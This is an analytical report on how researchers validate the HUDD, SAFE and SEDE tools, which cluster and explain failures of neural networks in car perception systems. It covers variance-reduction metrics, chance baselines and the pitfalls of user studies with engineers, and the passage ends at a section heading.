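# Validating safety-analysis tools for neural network components without user studies

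## What the tools produce and what there is to validate

Deep neural networks (DNNs) now do much of the perception work in cars, such as locating the driver's face in a camera image, estimating where the driver is looking, and recognising traffic signs. A network that does one such job inside a larger product is a DNN component. It will get some inputs wrong, and nobody can tell why by inspecting its learned weights. Researchers have therefore built safety-analysis tools, programs that sort a component's mistakes into groups and suggest what the mistakes in each group have in common, so that engineers can judge how dangerous they are. Validating such a tool means showing that its groups and explanations are correct and that engineers do better with it than without it. Watching engineers use the tool would be the natural test, but it is expensive and few people qualify as subjects. Most researchers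 instead use substitute measures, such as how similar the images in a group are or how much the network improves after retraining.

The most fully documented tools come from researchers at the University of Luxembourg who worked with IEE, a supplier of sensing systems for cars. IEE is developing a system that detects the direction of a driver's gaze. A camera on the instrument panel films the driver, and one network finds the face so that software can crop the picture to the eyes. A further network for each eye then assigns the gaze to one of eight directions, such as top left or top centre. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) ran such a gaze network on 132,630 test images, and it classified 95.95% of them correctly. The 5,371 images it got wrong are called failure-inducing images. The engineers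 have to work out under which conditions the network fails.

The accuracy figure doesn't show where the errors fall. Errors on 4% of images might be acceptable in a product if they are scattered evenly over drivers and moments, since the next camera frame would usually correct them. If the same errors are concentrated in images where the driver's head is turned far to one side, the system is unreliable at every junction. This is easy to miss in a test set. The simulator that generates the gaze images draws the horizontal angle of the head uniformly between 160 and 220 degrees, so few images have the head near either extreme, where one eye is barely visible. A network could fail on most of those images and still be very accurate on average.

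The rest of a safety analysis depends on identifying hazard-triggering events, which are conditions in the input that make the network fail and may thereby lead to a hazard. Once engineers can state such an event, they can estimate the probability of exposure to it. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of how often a shadow will partly cover a driver's face while her head is turned. Engineers can also choose a countermeasure. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) mentions a second camera at a different angle, or decisions that draw on radar as well as vision. Automotive safety standards require this kind of analysis, and engineers usually do it by looking through all the failure-inducing images. With 5,371 images, an engineer will probably notice the common conditions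 but may well miss a rare one.

### HUDD: clustering by what drove the output

HUDD, short for Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, starts from the idea that two images which fail for the same reason should leave similar traces inside the network. To get at the traces it uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that begins with the network's output score and hands it back, layer by layer, to the neurons that produced it. If $R_l$ is the relevance of neuron $l$ in one layer and $z_{il}$ is the contribution that neuron $i$ in the layer below made to it, then neuron $i$ receives

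$$R_i = \sum_l \frac{z_{il}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'l}}\, R_l .$$

So a neuron with relevance 6, fed by two neurons whose contributions are 2 and 1, passes 4 back to one and 2 to the other. The relevance scores of all the neurons in a layer form a matrix, the heatmap of that layer. (Heatmaps in this field usually mean coloured overlays on the picture. HUDD's are mostly internal and no one looks at them.)

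For each layer, HUDD rescales the heatmaps to a common range, computes the Euclidean distance between every pair, and clusters the images hierarchically. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. To choose the number of clusters, HUDD plots a size-weighted average of the distances within clusters against the number of clusters and finds the point beyond which more clusters barely reduce that average. It then keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. Because HUDD selects for tightness in heatmap distance, that tightness can't also count as evidence that the clusters are good, so the evidence has to come from some other property of the images.

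The tool outputs root cause clusters, which are groups of failure-inducing images meant to share a cause of failure. The name assumes this shared cause, which validation still has to establish. For the gaze network, HUDD produced 16 clusters, so an engineer who looks at five images from each inspects 80 images instead of 5,371. Some of the clusters that Fahmy and colleagues show contain eyes whose pupil is barely visible. In others, the gaze angle is close to the border between two of the eight directions. One contains eyes that look straight ahead, a direction for which the eight-way scheme has no label, so the network could not classify them correctly. More training images will help with the borderline angles, but only adding a ninth class will help with the eyes that look straight ahead.

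HUDD also uses the clusters for retraining. Engineers supply a pool of new, unlabelled images, and HUDD assigns each to the cluster that contains the failure-inducing image nearest to it, up to a quota per cluster. In the published experiments, the quotas add up to roughly 30% of the number of failures in the test set. For the gaze network, HUDD selected 1,615 of the 72,500 images in the pool. Engineers label only the selected images. HUDD then duplicates images at random until all clusters are equally large, so that rare and common causes get equal weight, and retrains the network on the old and new images together.

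### SAFE: clustering by how the images look

LRP has to be built into the network under analysis, which is awkward for unfamiliar architectures and impossible when a company has bought a network it may not modify. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the main reason for SAFE, which needs no access to the network's internals. SAFE passes each failure-inducing image through VGG-16, a public image-recognition network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and stores 512 of VGG-16's intermediate values. Principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data while keeping most of its variation, reduces these to 256.

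SAFE clusters images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. An image is a core point if it has a minimum number of neighbours within a set distance. Clusters grow outward from core points through their neighbours, so they can take any shape. An image that is near no core point counts as noise. SAFE sets both thresholds from the data. It selects new images close to core points for retraining.

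Two features of this design bear on validation. The first is that SAFE can discard rare cases as noise. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of ten images with the eye in an unusual position, which form a cluster if the minimum is ten or lower and drop out of the results if it is higher. They argue that the automatic procedure is unlikely to set the minimum above ten, but in their worked example on head poses it chose nine, which leaves little margin for a tool meant partly to reveal rare conditions. The second feature, which seems more basic, is that SAFE uses nothing from the failing network except the list of images it got wrong. Its distances reflect what a general-purpose network detects in the images, whereas HUDD's reflect what drove the failing network's outputs. SAFE may still produce better clusters, but it gives less direct support than HUDD for inferring that images that look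 alike also fail for the same reason.

### SEDE: from clusters to rules

With HUDD and SAFE, an engineer still has to look at a cluster and identify what its images share. She may notice that all the faces point left but miss that the light also comes from a particular angle. SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) is meant to describe these shared features for her. It works on real photographs, which have no record of exact head angles or lamp positions, so it uses a simulator, a program that renders images from known settings called simulator parameters.

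SEDE first runs HUDD on the real failure-inducing photographs. For each cluster it then carries out three evolutionary searches, in which it breeds and mutates lists of simulator parameters, renders the images and keeps the ones that score best:

1. The opening search looks for simulated images that belong to the cluster and differ from one another as much as possible. An image belongs if its heatmap lies no further from the cluster's most central member than the farthest original member does.
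2. For each of these, the next search looks for a similar image, still in the cluster, on which the network fails.
3. For each failing image, the last search looks for a near-identical one that the network gets right.

The searches are slow. Each runs for 100 rounds with 25 images at a time, and the first search alone took about 40 hours with the cruder of two simulators and 200 with the more realistic one.

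SEDE gives failing and passing images whose exact settings are known to PART, an algorithm that learns an ordered list of if-then rules. In an example from Fahmy and colleagues, the rules amount to saying that the network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned by at least 13.34 degrees and tilted by more than 60. The printed list has five rules, but the one with a 30-degree turn threshold is redundant. An engineer can estimate exposure much more easily from thresholds like these than from a folder of pictures. SEDE also uses the rules to render new images for retraining.

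PART leaves out any parameter whose range is the same for failing and passing images. SEDE adds those parameters back, using the lowest and highest values found among the failing images. In the example, this adds the condition that the head is looking up. The final expression mixes conditions that separate failure from success with conditions that only describe the cluster, and it doesn't mark which are which. SEDE also relies on HUDD's central assumption that all images in a cluster share one hazard-triggering event, and it will produce an expression even for a cluster of unrelated images.

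### The test networks

Fahmy and colleagues evaluated HUDD on six networks, and Attaoui and colleagues used the same six for SAFE. The test results below come from the HUDD experiments.

| Network | Task | Images | Test images | Accuracy | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | Gaze direction, eight classes | UnityEyes simulator | 132,630 | 95.95% | 5,371 |
| OC | Eye open or closed | UnityEyes simulator | 4,232 | 88.03% | 506 |
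| HPD | Head pose, nine classes | IEE's simulator | 2,825 | 44.07% | 1,580 |
| FLD | Position of 27 face landmarks | IEE's simulator | 2,825 | 44.99% | 1,554 |
| TSR | Traffic signs | Real photographs | 12,631 | 81.65% | 2,317 |
| OD | Eyeglasses worn or not | Real photographs (CelebA) | 5,276 | 84.12% | 838 |

FLD outputs positions rather than a class, so an image counts as a failure if the landmarks are off by more than four pixels on average. HPD and FLD scored low because they were trained on six computer-modelled faces and tested on a seventh. HPD reached 94.45% on its training images. (In a worked example, Attaoui and colleagues give HPD's test accuracy as 88.03%, which must be a slip, since 1,580 failures among 2,825 images gives 44.07%.) HPD fails on more than half of its test images, so it is slightly odd to ask when it fails, and its clusters may reflect the new face more than head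 poses.

SEDE's networks are different, despite their similar labels. HPD-F and HPD-H detect head poses, and a new FLD detects landmarks. All three were trained mostly on simulated images, then fine-tuned and tested on real ones. On the real test images, they scored 51.65%, 51.03% and 80.06%, respectively. The real photographs for the two head-pose networks show only two people, one used for fine-tuning and the other for testing.

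### Three claims

Anyone who offers such a tool makes three claims that are easy to confuse. The claim of coherence is that the images in a cluster share some feature. The claim of cause is that this feature makes the network fail. The claim of use, the only one about people, is that engineers who work with the tool reach better safety judgements than they would without it.

A coherent set of failing images can share a feature that didn't cause the failures. Fahmy and colleagues worry that a search could get stuck and render only blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees, even though eye colour makes no difference to the network. Inspecting the failing images alone wouldn't show which of the two shared features is irrelevant. To find out, one has to compare them with images on which the network succeeds, or change the suspected feature and see whether the failures go away.

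Even a tool that is right about causes may not help anyone. An engineer may look at a sound cluster and name the wrong feature. She may also trust the clusters so much that she stops asking about conditions missing from the test set, in which case the tool has made her judgement worse. Conversely, mediocre clusters might help simply because they get someone to look at images from every part of the data.

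The published evaluations do not keep these claims separate. The leading research question for HUDD, "Does HUDD enable engineers to identify the root causes of DNN errors?", appears to be about use. Fahmy and colleagues answer it from simulator parameters, with no engineer in the experiment, so their evidence concerns coherence and, less directly, cause. They leave a user study of the time savings to future work, and it was still future work in the 2022 tool paper.

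A well-known scheme for sorting evaluations helps here. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task, such as doctors who make diagnoses with the system's explanations in front of them. The baseline they recommend is how well people do with explanations that other people wrote. For a clustering tool that would presumably be groups a colleague had sorted by hand.
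- Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. The experimenter might show them an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output, or ask which of two explanations is better. An online questionnaire in which Attaoui and colleagues asked PhD students to name what a few images from a cluster had in common belongs here.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, say the sparsity of a model, and measures that.

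Their rule is that the claim should match the type of evaluation. A claim about one application calls for a test in that application or a human experiment on a closely related task. By that standard, the claim about a tool's use must be tested with people, and no amount of simulator data can fully replace them.

The scheme fits the other two claims less well, because it undervalues tests of them that don't involve people. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human, so in their scheme a test without people is always a stand-in for one with people. But whether a turned head makes the gaze network fail is a fact about the network and some images, not about human understanding, and an experiment on them tests it directly. Variance within a cluster is also a direct, though narrow, measure of coherence. It is a proxy only when used as evidence that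 engineers will benefit.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests that use such proxies instead of people most appropriate once earlier work has validated the class of model, for instance through human-grounded experiments. They also allow them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Their scheme is still in use, but not always with the condition of earlier validation. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI in decision support, recommends functionally-grounded evaluation where ethics approval is out of reach, where the method is still in development or where experiments on people raise ethical concerns, but it doesn't list prior validation with people. For HUDD and its successors, prior validation with people would be evidence that engineers judge risks better when the clusters score higher on the proxy measure.

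## Why user studies of these tools are difficult and biased

In the HUDD paper, Fahmy and colleagues say they analysed simulator parameters instead of testing the tool with engineers because they wanted to evaluate the clusters "objectively and systematically". They added that a user study "should be undertaken in the future". Their choice is reasonable because a variance computed from simulator settings is the same whoever computes it, and the computation covers every cluster, whereas a participant in an experiment can assess only a few before tiring. Fahmy and colleagues defend the measurements for SEDE on the same grounds.

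Without user studies, claims about how people will use a tool go untested. The SEDE paper lists as an advantage over HUDD that SEDE doesn't need experts who can spot what the images in a cluster have in common. That is a prediction about how well engineers will cope with lists of rules, but no engineers took part in the evaluation. Testing this prediction is difficult, and a badly run user study can be less informative than a good measurement without people.

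### Finding participants

A suitable participant has to understand neural networks, the product, and the safety standards that govern it, which for IEE are ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448. Few people carry out safety analyses of vision networks, and those the Luxembourg researchers could most easily ask work for IEE, which supplied the case studies and part of the funding. IEE's engineers already played a small part in the HUDD evaluation. HUDD produced 71 clusters for the face-landmark network, far more than for any other, and the engineers agreed that the task was complex enough to justify inspecting that many. They may be right, but because they are partners in the project, their approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

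Researchers usually recruit students instead of engineers. For the questionnaire on SAFE's clusters, Attaoui and colleagues recruited 19 PhD students at the universities of Luxembourg and Ottawa. All had a master's degree in computer science or an engineering degree, most knew the fundamentals of machine learning, and a few worked on safety-related topics. Each student saw images from three clusters and ticked the sentences that described what the images shared. When they saw five images, 89% answered correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the students knew the domain less well than engineers would, and conclude that 89% is a lower bound on what experienced practitioners would achieve.

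The students' 89% would be a lower bound for engineers if the two groups differed only in experience and did the same job. However, the students chose from a checklist of possible causes, while an engineer at work has to think of the cause herself, which is harder. The task also needed no background knowledge, as Attaoui and colleagues point out, so it left out the parts of a safety analysis that do need it, such as judging how often a condition will arise on the road. Students are good enough for testing whether people can see that a set of faces all look left, but their 89% is neither a lower nor an upper bound on how well safety engineers assess risks.

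### How many participants a study needs

Suppose that engineers who work without a tool diagnose the cause of a group of failures correctly 50% of the time, and that a tool raises this to 70%. That would be a large improvement. An experimenter splits the participants at random into two equal groups, one with the tool and one without, and each person makes one diagnosis. She wants 80% power, meaning that if the improvement is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.7$ and their average $\bar p = 0.6$, the standard formula for the size of each group is

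$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 93 .$$

So she needs about 186 engineers. (Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples and which Attaoui and colleagues used, pushes the figure to a little over 100 per group.)

A supplier might release 20 engineers for a day, though that is a guess and probably a generous one. With ten engineers per group, if five without the tool answer correctly, all ten with the tool must do so for Fisher's test to give a significant result. Nine is not enough. If the tool raised the true rate of correct answers from 50% to 70%, the result would be significant about one time in twenty. An experiment this small will almost certainly miss an improvement of that size, and the researchers may then report that the tool makes no difference.

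In the SAFE questionnaire, 17 of the 19 students identified the root cause correctly with five images per cluster and 14 did with fifteen, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.4). Attaoui and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of participants, but they also say the results clearly show that five images are no worse than more. A sample of 19 is too small to show that. Even the 89% success rate with five images has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 67% to 99%. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), a comparison of 99 ways to build such clusters, nonetheless cites the questionnaire as demonstrating that five images per cluster are enough to identify a root cause correctly.

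Asking each engineer for several diagnoses helps less than one might hope, because a skilled engineer tends to do well on all of them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two diagnoses by the same person, then $m$ diagnoses from each of $n$ people are worth

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten people, ten diagnoses each and a correlation of 0.2 (again an assumption), 100 diagnoses are worth about 36. However many more the ten engineers make, the total never gets past 50, and the experiment needs 93.

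### Learning effects

The other way to reduce the number of participants is to have everyone work both with and without the tool. If a person's two results are unrelated, the study needs about 96 engineers instead of 186, and fewer if the same people tend to succeed both times. But an engineer who learns from the first method that the gaze network fails on heads turned far to one side will still know this when she tries the second method on the same network.

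The engineer therefore needs a second network for the second method, and networks differ in difficulty. With five images, Attaoui and colleagues found that 80% of answers were correct for the gaze network and 100% for the head-pose network. Each percentage comes from only a few answers, but the 20-point gap between networks is as large as the effect in the sample-size example. The experimenter has to balance the order of the methods and the pairing of methods with networks, which makes four combinations. With twenty engineers, each combination gets five people.

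Balancing also assumes that what people learn carries over equally in both directions, which is probably not true here. People who use HUDD first learn that failures come in groups, and they may then sort images into groups by hand when they no longer have the tool. Working by hand first doesn't teach them a comparable technique to use with HUDD.

Attaoui and colleagues sensibly asked each student three questions about three different networks, and chose the clusters and images at random. But they don't say whether they randomised the order of the 5-, 10- and 15-image questions. If everyone answered the 15-image question last, fatigue could explain some of the drop from 89% to 74%, which they attribute to mental load and to stray images in the larger sets.

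### Confidential data

Fahmy and colleagues have published SEDE's code, IEE's simulators and the data they generated. They could not publish the real face photographs for the landmark network because IEE collected them under privacy agreements. An outside laboratory could therefore run a user study on simulated faces, but only people covered by the agreements could take part in a study on the photographs. The experimenter would again have to recruit the supplier's own staff, and nobody outside could repeat the experiment to check it.

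### Days of work in an hour

At ten seconds per image, an engineer without a tool needs about 15 hours to look through the gaze network's 5,371 failures. With HUDD, she would inspect 80 images, which takes 13 minutes. If the experiment allows one hour per participant, an engineer using HUDD can finish, but one without it will see only 360 images, about 7% of the failures. If 20 of the failures share a rare cause, she can expect to see one or two of them. The tool will then appear to reveal rare causes that manual inspection misses, even though much of the difference comes from the time limit.

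Conversely, the short session leaves out some of the time and effort the tool requires. HUDD's clustering step took between 40 minutes and 14 hours in Fahmy and colleagues' experiments, and SEDE's searches take days, so participants would receive finished results and never deal with a failed run or a setting that needed changing.

Without a user study, researchers have to assume how long people take. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* estimates the effort saved as one minus the number of clusters divided by the number of images. This assumes that inspecting a whole cluster, shown as an animation, takes no more work than inspecting one image. The estimated saving for the recommended method is 91%, but it drops to about 55% if a cluster takes as long as five images. The method also produced 174 clusters for 28 distinct causes, about six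 per cause, and the paper assumes that engineers will handle the repeats easily. They may, but an engineer who has seen the same cause six times might start to skim and miss a new cause in the next cluster. A timed experiment with a few dozen people would settle much of this.

### No agreed right answer

The experimenter has to know the correct diagnosis to score a participant's answer. Attaoui and colleagues turned each of their unsafe values, the parameter values near which they expected a network to fail, into a sentence such as "The eyes are abnormally open". They counted a student's diagnosis of a cluster as correct if it matched the unsafe value for that cluster.

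The list of unsafe values is a set of informed guesses about the network. One entry is a face that looks straight ahead, which few engineers would think of as a hazard. The list is also incomplete. In the HUDD experiments, two clusters of head-pose failures matched none of its entries. Fahmy and colleagues looked at the images and saw white teeth, which never appear in the training images and stand out in grey-scale pictures. A participant who noticed the teeth would have made the best diagnosis available, but a study that used the list as its answer key could not count it as correct.

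Some networks have no answer key. Landmark errors often depend on combinations of conditions, such as a head position and a lamp angle that together cast a shadow across the face, and Attaoui and colleagues could not define unsafe values for them. They left the landmark network out of the questionnaire for that reason, along with the two networks that work on real photographs. The questionnaire therefore covered the networks whose failures are easiest to describe, but a tool's value to engineers probably depends more on the others.

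### Participants who favour the experimenter's tool

People in experiments pick up cues about what the experimenter hopes to find, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and tend to respond accordingly. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, measured this effect in 450 short interviews in Bangalore. In the main experiment, an interviewer showed each of 200 men the same 21-second music video on two identical phones, told him that one phone used her new video player, and asked which looked better, if either. The interviewer's player was preferred by 103 men and the other by 41, while 56 saw no difference.

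Dell and colleagues found that the ratio depended on both the interviewer and the participants. Auto-rickshaw drivers interviewed by a foreign researcher with a translator favoured the interviewer's player by 5 to 1. Students at an elite graduate institute, whose social standing was close to the interviewers', favoured the interviewer's player by 2.3 to 1 when she was foreign and 1.7 to 1 when she was local, though the last result, 24 against 14, could be chance. The researchers then made one video plainly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. One student in 50 chose the worse video when the interviewer claimed neither, and ten did when she said it was hers.

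One student praised the frame rate and reduced blur of the interviewer's video player, although both phones were showing the same file. Dell and colleagues conclude that participants mostly weren't being polite but had convinced themselves that the interviewer's player was better. This should worry anyone who plans to interview engineers, because a detailed technical justification from an expert user is weaker evidence than it looks.

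The students who answered the SAFE questionnaire were in a similar position. They studied at universities where Lionel Briand, one of HUDD's developers, holds posts, and the questionnaire opened with a description of SAFE. However, they had to choose correct answers rather than say whether they liked the tool, so wanting to please the experimenter would have been little help.

Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, tested how believing that a device is new affects people. The label changed their preferences and interpretations more than their performance, and people who were more at ease with technology were no less biased in their judgements. But performance also improved slightly, with participants missing the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and making up to 7.2% fewer errors with the "new" keyboard. Scored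 tasks therefore protect well against this bias, but not completely, since people may try harder with a device they believe is new.

### Preference, performance and artificial tasks

Even people who report their preferences honestly can prefer the wrong tool. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on 6 of 24 plates. The advice came with one of two types of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four similar plates and left people to draw their own conclusion. Deductive explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Each participant saw one type for half of the plates and the other type for the rest.

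In one online experiment, participants predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the real one, and it forces people to study the explanation. In another, participants made the decision themselves and could use or ignore the AI's advice. Participants trusted and preferred inductive explanations on the proxy task but deductive ones on the real task. Yet on the real task they were better at noticing the AI's errors with inductive explanations, so a researcher who relied on their stated preferences would have chosen the type of explanation with which people missed more errors.

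The inductive explanations resemble HUDD's example images, and the deductive ones resemble SEDE's rules. Engineers might prefer SEDE's rules but catch fewer of the tool's mistakes with them. The experiment can't establish this, since it involved online workers and plates of food, but it is a good reason not to choose between the tools by asking engineers which they prefer.

The SAFE questionnaire was also closer to a proxy task than to the real one, because it told participants to study the images, whereas engineers at work decide for themselves how closely to look. Buçinca and colleagues found a related problem when they ran an in-person study in which participants said aloud what they were thinking, a method often used to observe experts. They concluded that talking through a decision may make people put more effort into it.

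### Overtrust

Engineers could plausibly trust an analysis tool too much, given several findings that Buçinca and colleagues cite. In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people who received misleading explanations of a biased model trusted it almost ten times as much as people whose explanations revealed the bias. Green and Chen found that people who were more confident in their performance did worse. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone.

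A study can detect overtrust only if the tool is sometimes wrong and the experimenter knows when. The food experiment met this condition by placing AI errors at fixed positions in the sequence. The SAFE questionnaire did not, because every set of images came from a cluster that SAFE had produced. To test for overtrust, an experimenter could mix in groups of unrelated failures and count how many participants still name a common cause, or remove a cluster for a known cause and see whether anyone looks for it. In Green and Chen's work, people did best when they had to make their own decision before seeing the machine's, so engineers might reduce overtrust by writing down the causes they suspect before they open the clusters.

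### Authors who choose the tasks

The people who evaluate a tool are usually the people who built it, and they decide which failures it will face. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* acknowledges a risk of bias because the researchers planted faults in the test data and created that dataset with their own approach in mind. The paper responds that the clustering methods need no prior knowledge of the data and that others can repeat the experiments with any faults they like. The second response is stronger, because a method that needs no prior knowledge of the data can still do well if someone picked faults that are easy to see.

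That example had no human participants, but a user study has the same problem, and its authors also choose the time limit, the baseline and the wording of the answers. Attaoui and colleagues drew clusters at random, so they could not show only the most impressive ones, but they drew them from the three networks for which they had an answer key.

### What good design can remove

Random assignment prevents the better engineers from ending up with the tool through their own choice or the experimenter's. With groups of ten, though, chance can still put most of the strong engineers in the same group. Scoring participants' answers keeps their preferences out of the result and makes politeness much less of a factor, but it also makes the result depend on the answer key, including any errors and gaps.

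Blinding hides from participants and session leaders which tool is the experimenter's, so it directly addresses the effect that Dell and colleagues measured. They mainly advise interviewers to dissociate themselves from any particular solution and to collect facts rather than opinions. Blinding is easy when comparing HUDD with SAFE, because both produce folders of images, and an outsider could run the sessions with the folders labelled A and B. It is harder with SEDE, whose rules look nothing like a folder of images. It is impossible when comparing a tool with no tool, which is the comparison that matters most to a supplier, because engineers who receive sorted images know that something has sorted them. An experimenter could give the other participants randomly sorted images, but they would soon notice that the groupings make no sense.

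Someone other than the developers can choose the failures and decide how to score the results before the data come in, which largely removes the bias from the developers' choices. Better study design can't fix the shortage of safety engineers, or supply a correct diagnosis when nobody knows it. A session of an hour or two also can't reproduce ordinary work. Participants know that someone is watching and that the clusters are the point of the exercise, so they look at them carefully. Researchers would have to follow engineers at work to learn whether they still look that carefully after six months with the tool, and whether they still search for conditions that appear in none of its clusters.

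## Simulator parameters as a measure of coherence and cause

The HUDD, SAFE and SEDE papers assess a cluster's coherence by checking whether its images have similar values for some simulator parameter. The HUDD and SAFE papers also check whether the network was expected to fail at those values, and take a match as evidence of cause. However, the thresholds are loose, and for some networks a meaningless grouping could pass.

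### Variance reduction

For a cluster $C$ and a parameter $p$, the variance reduction is

$$RR_C(p) = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of } p \text{ in } C}{\text{variance of } p \text{ in a reference set}} .$$

For HUDD and SAFE, the reference set is all the images on which the network failed. A reduction of 1 means that all the images in the cluster have the same value, 0 means that they vary as much as failures in general, and a negative reduction means that they vary more.

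In an invented example, a cluster of five eye images has horizontal head angles of 205, 210, 215, 215 and 220 degrees. Their average is 213 and their variance is 32.5. If the head angles of all the failures spread evenly between 160 and 220 degrees, the reference variance is 300, so the reduction is $1 - 32.5/300$, or 89%. The same five images have light intensities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, on a scale where failures in general spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance is then 0.103 against a reference variance of 0.083, a reduction of −24%, so the images are similar in head angle but not in light intensity.

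Fahmy and colleagues used 13 parameters for the two networks that process images of eyes. Some came from the simulator, such as iris size, and they computed others from coordinates in the picture, such as the distance between the pupil and the lower eyelid. For the head-pose network, they used the colour of the lamp and the positions and directions of the lamp, camera and head, with each axis as a separate parameter. For the landmark network, they used 54 parameters, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the 27 landmarks. They didn't know in advance how many parameters a cause would involve, so they counted a cluster as a success if at least one parameter had a high reduction, with the threshold set at 50%.

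Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so halving it reduces the standard deviation by only 29%. If head angles in general are spread evenly over 60 degrees, a cluster spread evenly over 42 of those degrees meets the 50% threshold, and an engineer looking at the pictures probably wouldn't notice the difference. A 90% reduction in variance narrows the range to 19 degrees, which she might well notice.

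### Results for HUDD and SAFE

The table gives the percentage of clusters in which at least one parameter reached the threshold. GD is the gaze network, OC detects whether an eye is open, HPD detects head pose and FLD locates face landmarks. The SAFE figures are medians over ten trainings of each network, except for FLD, which Attaoui and colleagues could run only once because IEE had supplied the trained network.

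| Network | HUDD, 50% reduction | HUDD, 90% reduction | SAFE, 50% reduction | SAFE, 90% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| OC | 57% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| HPD | 100% | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| FLD | 96% | 85% | 100% | 90% |

HUDD's clusters do well even at the stricter threshold, except those for OC. Only 8 of the 14 OC clusters had a parameter with half the usual variance, and three had no parameter whose variance was even 20% lower than usual. The images in those three clusters were hardly more alike than failures in general on anything the simulator recorded.

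SAFE's figures are higher at the 90% threshold for all four networks. At 70% and 80%, HUDD did better on HPD, with 100% of clusters against SAFE's medians of 94% and 92%. Attaoui and colleagues conclude that SAFE is significantly better wherever its median is higher, with p-values as low as 0.001, the smallest possible in their test with ten runs. However, they ran HUDD only once per network, because its distance calculations are slow, and compared SAFE's runs with that one result as if it were exact. A second HUDD run on a newly trained network might have given a different percentage. The p-values therefore overstate how certain the difference is, though for OC the gap between 29% and 100% is too large for this to matter much.

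Attaoui and colleagues give another explanation for the OC gap. SAFE divided the OC failures into 26 clusters and HUDD into 14, and smaller clusters are more likely to contain similar images. SAFE can also discard stray images as noise, whereas HUDD must assign every failure to a cluster. A single stray image can stop a cluster from counting as a success on a parameter. If 14 images have the same value and a fifteenth lies three standard deviations away, the reduction drops from 100% to 40%, which is too low to count.

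### What chance would produce

A cluster succeeds if any one of its parameters is unusually uniform, so with 13 parameters it has 13 chances to succeed by luck. The papers don't report how often clusters would succeed by chance. The estimates below were calculated for this report.

Suppose that the 13 parameters are independent and normally distributed, and that a tool puts failures into clusters of 15 completely at random. Fifteen is the average size that Attaoui and colleagues report for SAFE's OC clusters. For one parameter, 14 times the ratio of the cluster's variance to the reference variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. The ratio is a half or less with probability $P(\chi^2_{14} \le 7) = 0.065$. The probability that this happens for at least one of the 13 parameters is

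$$1 - (1 - 0.065)^{13} \approx 0.58 .$$

So about 58% of random clusters would pass at the 50% threshold. Almost none would pass at 90%, where the probability is about 1 in 9,000. Cluster size makes a large difference:

| Images per random cluster | Some parameter reduced by 50% | Some parameter reduced by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 21% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.5% |
| 15 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 36 | 8% | practically none |

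The last row matches HUDD's OC clusters, which contain 36 images on average, so HUDD's 57% is well above the 8% expected by chance. For SAFE, chance alone would give 58%, compared with its actual 100%, so comparing the tools at the 50% threshold is close to useless. The comparison at 90% is informative because chance can hardly explain either tool's result unless many of the clusters are much smaller than average. Three HUDD clusters lack even a 20% reduction, although about 95% of random groups of 36 images would show at least that much.

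These estimates depend on how the parameters are distributed and correlated. A uniformly distributed parameter produces extreme sample variances less often than a normally distributed one, and if all 13 were uniform, the 58% would fall to roughly 20%. Correlation also lowers the percentage, and some of these parameters must be correlated, because the distance from the pupil to the upper eyelid changes with the eye opening. If the 13 parameters carry only as much information as eight independent ones, the figure is 42%.

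Correlation between parameters matters most for FLD, where HUDD's 71 clusters contain about 22 images each. If the 54 parameters were independent, 79% of random clusters of that size would have at least one parameter with half the usual variance or less, which would make the reported 96% look unremarkable. But landmarks move together when the head moves, and if the 54 coordinates amount to ten independent parameters, only 25% of random clusters would meet the same threshold. The published percentages are not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth. The 85% at the stricter threshold is much better evidence, because random clusters of 22 images would almost never meet that threshold under either assumption.

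HUDD's clusters contain on average over 300 images for GD and about 90 for HPD, so chance isn't a serious explanation at either threshold.

### SEDE's different reference set

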